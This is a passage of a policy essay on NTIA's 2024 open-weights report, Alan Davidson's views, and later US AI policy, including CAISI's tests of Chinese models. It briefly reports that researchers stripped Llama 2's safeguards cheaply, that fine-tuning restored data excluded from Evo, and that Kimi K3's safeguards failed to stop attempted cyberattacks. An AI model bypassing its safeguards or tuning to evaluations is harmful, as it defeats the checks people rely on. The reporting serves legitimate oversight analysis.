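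NTIA therefore needed other reasons to allow releases. It argued that restrictions would cut off evidence the government needed, because outside researchers learn about models by working with their weights. It also feared that restrictions would drive talent and investment abroad, and noted that the risk would remain if other countries kept releasing comparable models. These are sensible points, but NTIA admitted that marginal benefits are as hard to quantify as marginal risks, so its choice rested on a judgment that openness was worth keeping until someone showed otherwise. While at Mozilla, Davidson had reached a similar judgment about the Internet.

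A rough measure may have been enough for the models of 2024. In the pathogen example, the government didn't need to know whether an open model got people to step five or step six, as long as it was confident that none got them near step ten. The imprecision matters more as models improve. NTIA relied mainly on closed models usually being the first to show a dangerous ability, which would give officials time to act before open models caught up.

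There was some reason to expect that time to grow. Withers (2024) wrote in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that the cost of training a leading model would pass $1 billion within a few years if spending trends continued, and that developers were becoming more secretive about their methods. Mistral had published the weights of its earlier flagship models but not those of its new one, Mistral Large. But the warning is useful only if government finds out what closed models can do and acts before open models catch up. NTIA conceded that, without better research and monitoring, evidence for a restriction might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model.

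### The comparison with open-source software

In his December 2023 speech, Davidson put "open source" in air quotes and said that open-source AI was "very different" from open-source software. In July 2024, when Axios asked about the report's long-term effect, he drew an analogy to open-source software, which he said people had come to see as safer because many of them could look at it, understand it and help find bugs.

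Davidson did not quite contradict himself, since software and AI models can differ and still have something in common, but he compared them in a respect where they differ a great deal. Withers, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained that publishing software protects its users from flaws that somebody else might exploit. With a powerful AI model, the user may be the danger. Publishing the weights makes it easier for that person to remove the safeguards, and volunteers looking for bugs cannot prevent this.

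Weights are also much harder to read than code. A programmer can look at the part of a program that checks passwords and see that it accepts a blank one. A file of weights contains billions of numbers, with no labels to show which ones make the model biased or let it explain a virus, so researchers have to learn from them by experiment. They can run the model as often as they like without the developer's filters, retrain it to see which abilities its safety training had only hidden, and study how its internal parts respond to different questions. But they can't reliably discover what data the developer used or prove that the model has no hidden fault. NTIA said that access to the weights was not sufficient for exhaustive testing but was "necessary for most useful testing".

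Even that shows only that testers need the weights. The Johns Hopkins center pointed out that developers of closed models could give outside safety experts access, which is one of the intermediate positions on Davidson's gradient. Public release has the added advantage that developers can't choose who critiques their models.

Fixes also work differently for open models than for open-source software. When volunteers find a bug in open-source software, its maintainers publish a fix, and users who want to be safe install it. If researchers find that an open model can help make a weapon, the developer can publish a safer version, but anybody who wants the weapon will keep the old one. Davidson's comparison works best for faults that hurt a model's own users, such as a medical model leaking patients' records, because those users want the fault found and fixed.

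### The case for restrictions, and Davidson's reply

The Johns Hopkins center made the best case for preparing restrictions, partly because it accepted that the models of early 2024 did not substantially help people plan biological attacks. It argued that their abilities were "a poor proxy" for those of future models. The existing studies were small and could easily have missed a real effect. In one by OpenAI, experts using GPT-4 were more accurate on all five measures of attack planning, though not by a statistically significant amount. None of the studies had tested a model deliberately trained on virology, or a language model combined with specialized software for designing proteins and DNA. A lack of laboratory skill might also become less of an obstacle, since people could increasingly rent automated laboratories and use them remotely.

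The center also doubted that developers could make a model safe before publishing it. Researchers at MIT had spent only $200 on computing to remove the safeguards that stopped Llama 2 70B from answering questions about virology. The developers of Evo, a model for designing DNA and proteins, had taken the stronger precaution of excluding viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of a family of viruses that infect humans. Those viruses are not known to cause disease, and gene therapists use them, so this was not an attack, but it showed that other people can add back the kind of data a developer leaves out.

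The center recommended that government consider narrow export controls on models with dangerous biological abilities, and plan for such models before they arrived. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) went further and urged government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Withers was also concerned that, although the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China, a Chinese laboratory could download an American model that it lacked the chips to train.

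Davidson responded to such worries in an Associated Press interview, which *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (O'Brien, 2024) reported on July 30. He said that a year earlier there had been "a strong narrative about risk" from AI systems that were too powerful. He was still concerned about safety, but the report took "a more balanced view" that recognized the benefits of openness.

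This answers people who wanted to restrict the models of 2024, but not the Johns Hopkins center, which had asked the government to prepare for later models. NTIA's report addressed the center's request better than Davidson's interviews did, because it treated biological weapons as a risk to monitor and named export-control law as one possible basis for restrictions. But NTIA did not give the center a commitment to act once models reached a stated level of danger.

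To address the problem of irreversibility, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2024) proposed a compromise of "precautionary friction", meaning short delays and tests before release, in proportion to the risk. NTIA wanted government to decide which models needed testing before release, but it did not say that developers would have to wait for the results.

### Support, and complaints from the other side

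Many of the groups that welcomed the report had backgrounds close to Davidson's, and he had worked for two of them. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) praised the focus on marginal risk, and the Center for Democracy and Technology told MeriTalk that NTIA had "correctly concluded" that the evidence did not yet justify new restrictions. Because of these ties, their approval is weak evidence that he had persuaded anyone, though they may still be right.

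Cody Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, gave a fuller defense in *NTIA's Balanced Approach*. He argued that NTIA was doing more than waiting, because it wanted government to hire experts and build the means to detect harm. He preferred to regulate harmful uses of AI through civil rights law, privacy law and required testing, and to ban a use where nothing else would prevent the harm. This approach works well when a bank uses an open model to make biased lending decisions, since a regulator can find and punish the bank. It helps much less against an anonymous person making a weapon, who is already breaking the law.

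Opponents of regulation mostly objected to restrictions, which NTIA had declined to recommend. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of the think tank where Daniel Castro worked, had told the agency to learn from earlier disputes over encryption. It expected restrictions on open models to slow innovation and make American companies less competitive without addressing the risks. Other commenters told NTIA that the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights, as some courts have found for open-source software. The agency left that question to later legal analysis.

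*Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, published in the newsletter From the New World, also praised the report's treatment of weapons, but said there was no scientific basis for a definition based on tens of billions of parameters. It warned mainly that officials would use concern about bias to impose their politics on AI. It disputed NTIA's claim that open weights greatly improve testing for discrimination, noting that a lawsuit cited in the report concerned a closed hiring tool. Outsiders can test such a tool by submitting matched résumés and comparing the results. Having the weights lets them run more tests and look for causes, but isn't essential for finding discrimination.

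NTIA itself gave the main reasons monitoring could go too far. It would cost the government money, burden small companies in particular, and might expose trade secrets if developers had to disclose too much. In July, Davidson responded by proposing to rely first on voluntary information sharing and impose requirements only if needed. That spares small companies, but it leaves the government dependent on what developers choose to tell it, which was the problem his proposals for AI audits were meant to solve.

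## What became of this work after January 2025?

In July 2024 Axios asked Davidson whether the reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110 could survive a Trump administration, or whether Congress needed to pass a transparency law. He replied that people in both parties wanted to support AI innovation and also cared about privacy, security and safety. This made him hopeful that NTIA's approaches would be "sustainable over time". He didn't say whether the reporting requirements would last.

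He was discussing the open-weights report, so his prediction covered leaving open models unrestricted for now and having the government monitor them. It did not strictly cover the independent audits he had called for at Yale, which already had less support.

### What the revocation ended

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda and gives no reason specific to AI. Trump gave one three days later in a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a policy of "global AI dominance".

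The revocation of Biden's order mattered most for the reporting rules. It ended the instruction to the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers. But the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for that instruction, remained in force, so a later president could try to require the reports again.

NTIA had already completed its assignment, and its open-weights report was not binding, so there was no rule to repeal. The revocation had even less bearing on the accountability report. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the agency requested comments for that report on April 13, 2023, six months before Biden signed the order.

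NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) was still on the agency's website in April 2026, and a chapter of its open-weights report, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, was still there in June. But the White House's 2025 plan for AI does not mention the open-weights report in its section on open models, and NTIA's current head, Arielle Roth, mentioned neither report in her written testimony to Congress in June 2026.

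### Open models

The White House published that plan in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the text, has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, and most of its reasons would have been familiar to Davidson. According to the plan, startups can build on open models without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can avoid sending sensitive data to an outside company, and academic researchers often need the weights for rigorous experiments. NTIA (2024) had also recommended open weights to benefit small companies, researchers and nonprofits.

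The plan also treats open models as a tool of foreign policy. It says they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, so the United States needs leading ones "founded on American values". In 2024 NTIA had used foreign competition as an argument against restrictions, while the plan makes the spread of American models a goal in itself.

A bigger difference is that Davidson's position left room for restrictions if the evidence changed. The plan says that the decision to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and its section on open models names no evidence that would change this. Davidson was right that support for openness would last, but the administration dropped the condition he had attached to it.

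The plan changed NTIA's task from asking whether people should have open models, as it had in 2024, to getting more people to use them. It asks the agency to bring stakeholders together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt these models. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* points out that the same agency had asked the public about open weights under Biden.

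### Who monitors open models now?

The administration kept the government's main AI testing body, the AI Safety Institute, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI later did some of the evidence-gathering that NTIA had recommended, especially on Chinese open-weight models.

Some of this work had purposes that NTIA's report did not emphasize. The Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and the center found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, according to NIST, its parent agency. The center also found that, a month after release, the model had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age. Downloads are a crude measure of use, but NTIA had wanted the government to study how people use open models as well as what the models can do.

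CAISI's test of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, came closer to an audit as Davidson described it. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and found that the model performed closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026)). On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, the model scored 90%, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6.

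The gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public tests, since the public and private tests measure different skills. But a private test is a sensible response to Deborah Raji's warning that vendors can rig an audit they know is coming. The private test also shows that when a model's weights are public, outsiders can check the developer's claims without the developer's cooperation, as Davidson had hoped.

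The center's results also give a rough estimate of NTIA's "policymaking runway", the lead that closed models have over open ones. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall abilities resembled those of a closed American model from December 2025, and its cyber abilities resembled those of one from February 2026. On that evidence, the runway was about six months for overall abilities and four for cyber abilities, which is a short time to recognize a danger, agree on a response and put it into effect.

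CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after that model's release. It was quicker with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British government's testers, appeared four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks but ahead of GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

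An early warning like this can help people who defend computer networks. It is much less useful for restricting the weights, the other response NTIA had in mind, because the US government can't order a Chinese company to keep them private. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 also don't state a level of ability at which the government would act.

### Testing before release

In June 2026 the administration moved closer to the pre-release testing that NTIA had discussed. Trump signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described the order as a sharp change of direction. Security agencies set a classified standard for cyber abilities, and developers are asked to share any model that meets it,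 which the order calls a "covered frontier model".

The scheme resembles Davidson's idea of independent evaluation, but without his emphasis on evidence that outsiders can examine. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. If the standard is badly designed, no outsider can notice. The government has a good reason for some secrecy, though, because a published test of hacking skills could help attackers and let developers train for it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers check the standard without publishing it, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money.

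The secrecy now covers the testing framework as well as the tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished a voluntary framework in August but had not released it by September. Without it, the public can't tell what a model that passed was tested for, which is hard to reconcile with NTIA's idea of "earned trust".

On September 29 Trump unveiled another AI order and an agreement with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not said how it will check their compliance, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),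 an Associated Press story from November.

The testing center was struggling by then. It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent director. In April the administration had hired and fired one within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The center had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress had begun asking why. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

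In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers. Some critics told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or bury the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center attention and money. Both could happen, and more money would not make up for a loss of trust in the findings.

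Davidson had expected the capacity for monitoring to develop quickly, and the work on Chinese models suggests that he was right about the technical side. He said less about how to keep a testing body independent, though NTIA's plan depended on officials being willing to hear and publish bad news.

### Audits and the states

Davidson's call for the government to require audits of the highest-risk systems has fared worse. The Action Plan, the June testing scheme and the September agreement all leave developers free to refuse an independent audit. The plan proposes an "AI evaluations ecosystem", with better measurement methods, regular meetings for agencies and researchers, and guidelines for agencies that want to test their own systems. It also suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. These steps could supply some of the agreed standards that Davidson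 said auditors needed, but they don't require anyone to use those standards.

The government has more control over what it buys. NIST reports that CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI for federal purchase. The Action Plan says agencies should buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". Somebody has to decide what counts as objective, which raises the same concern about speech as an audit for misinformation.

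Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, see a similar change in how agencies manage their own AI. They argue that agencies under Biden had to build safeguards in order to use AI, and that under Trump the safeguards remain but the priority is getting systems into use. That makes audits harder to require, because an audit is useful only if someone is willing to delay or stop a system that fails.

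States were the other possible source of audit requirements, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order to discourage state AI laws. According to the order (Federal Register, 2025), fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially startups. Daniel Castro had similarly complained about overlapping rules when NTIA's accountability report came out. The order gave Commerce 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs or that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Disclosure was the first step in Davidson's chain of accountability, so a broad reading of the disclosure provision could deprive auditors of the information they need to start.

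The order singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it may force models to give false results. Whether the law would do this depends on the measure of bias. If a lending model accurately predicts that one group of applicants will default more often, a rule requiring equal approval rates could make the lender override that prediction, which is the order's concern. But if the model overestimates that group's risk, correcting the bias makes it more accurate.

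The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could give auditors consistent requirements to work with, or it could replace stronger state rules with a weaker one.

### NTIA under Arielle Roth

The December order used NTIA's broadband grants to pressure the states. It directed Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, to make states with laws on the "onerous" list ineligible, as far as federal law allowed, for the roughly $20 billion left over from the agency's main broadband program.

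Roth faced questions about this at a House hearing on June 30, 2026, three months after the notice was due. She said NTIA had made "no final decision" and would comply with the law, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Doris Matsui, still the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said her state, California, should not have to choose between its AI laws and connecting rural communities. In her opening statement, Matsui (2026) said Congress had never authorized NTIA to override state AI laws.

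Republicans had made much the same complaint about Davidson, whom they accused of using broadband grants to regulate prices. Roth testified that the program she inherited was full of "extralegal social mandates". Both sides have a point about grants in general, because when an agency attaches conditions that Congress did not write, the next administration can attach opposite ones.

That autumn, states still did not know what they could do with the money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced in February that there were no plans to withhold it, according to *Nondeployment Funds Still in Limbo* (2026), a post on POTs and PANs, a broadband consultant's blog. In early September NTIA invited applications for some unused funds to reach places that earlier rounds had missed, Roll Call reported in *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). But at the end of that month states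 were still waiting to learn how they could use the full amount, Keith (2026) writes in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

Roth's prepared testimony shows how far NTIA's interest in AI had shifted. *Written Statement of Arielle Roth* (Roth, 2026) places AI in a line of inventions, from the telegraph to the Internet, that she says expanded freedom and "not government control". She describes a $53 million funding round for wireless networks built around AI, and a meeting of about 100 people on supply problems in American robotics. The statement does not mention audits, or the effort to promote open models that the Action Plan had assigned to her agency. Roth did ask for better evidence about screens in classrooms, much as Davidson had about AI, complaining that schools had adopted them faster than anyone had rigorously studied the effects.

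Events in Congress offer some support for Davidson's belief in a bipartisan middle ground. Attempts there to override state AI laws failed because members of both parties defended the states' authority, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). But members who want states to be free to regulate may disagree about what the rules should be, and blocking a federal ban on state laws takes much less agreement than passing a federal audit law.

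### Davidson at Databricks

Davidson is now head of government affairs at Databricks, which sells software for managing data and building AI systems. The company has a commercial interest in open models because its customers can run them on its platform. It released its own open model, DBRX, in March 2024, while NTIA was studying open weights. Davidson has supported openness since at least his years at Mozilla, long before he took this job, but the company's interest is a reason to weigh what he says about open models for Databricks differently from what he said as a public official.

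The program for Databricks' 2026 conference listed Davidson as moderator of a session on AI policy. The company's *Navigating the Realities of AI Policy* (2026) describes a "Deregulation Paradox", in which the federal government dismantles AI rules while states write more of their own. It says that American legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025 and warns of a "regulatory patchwork". In Pittsburgh, Davidson had treated a much smaller number of AI bills as a hopeful sign. The warning comes from promotional text that does not quote him, so it is not evidence that he has changed his mind.
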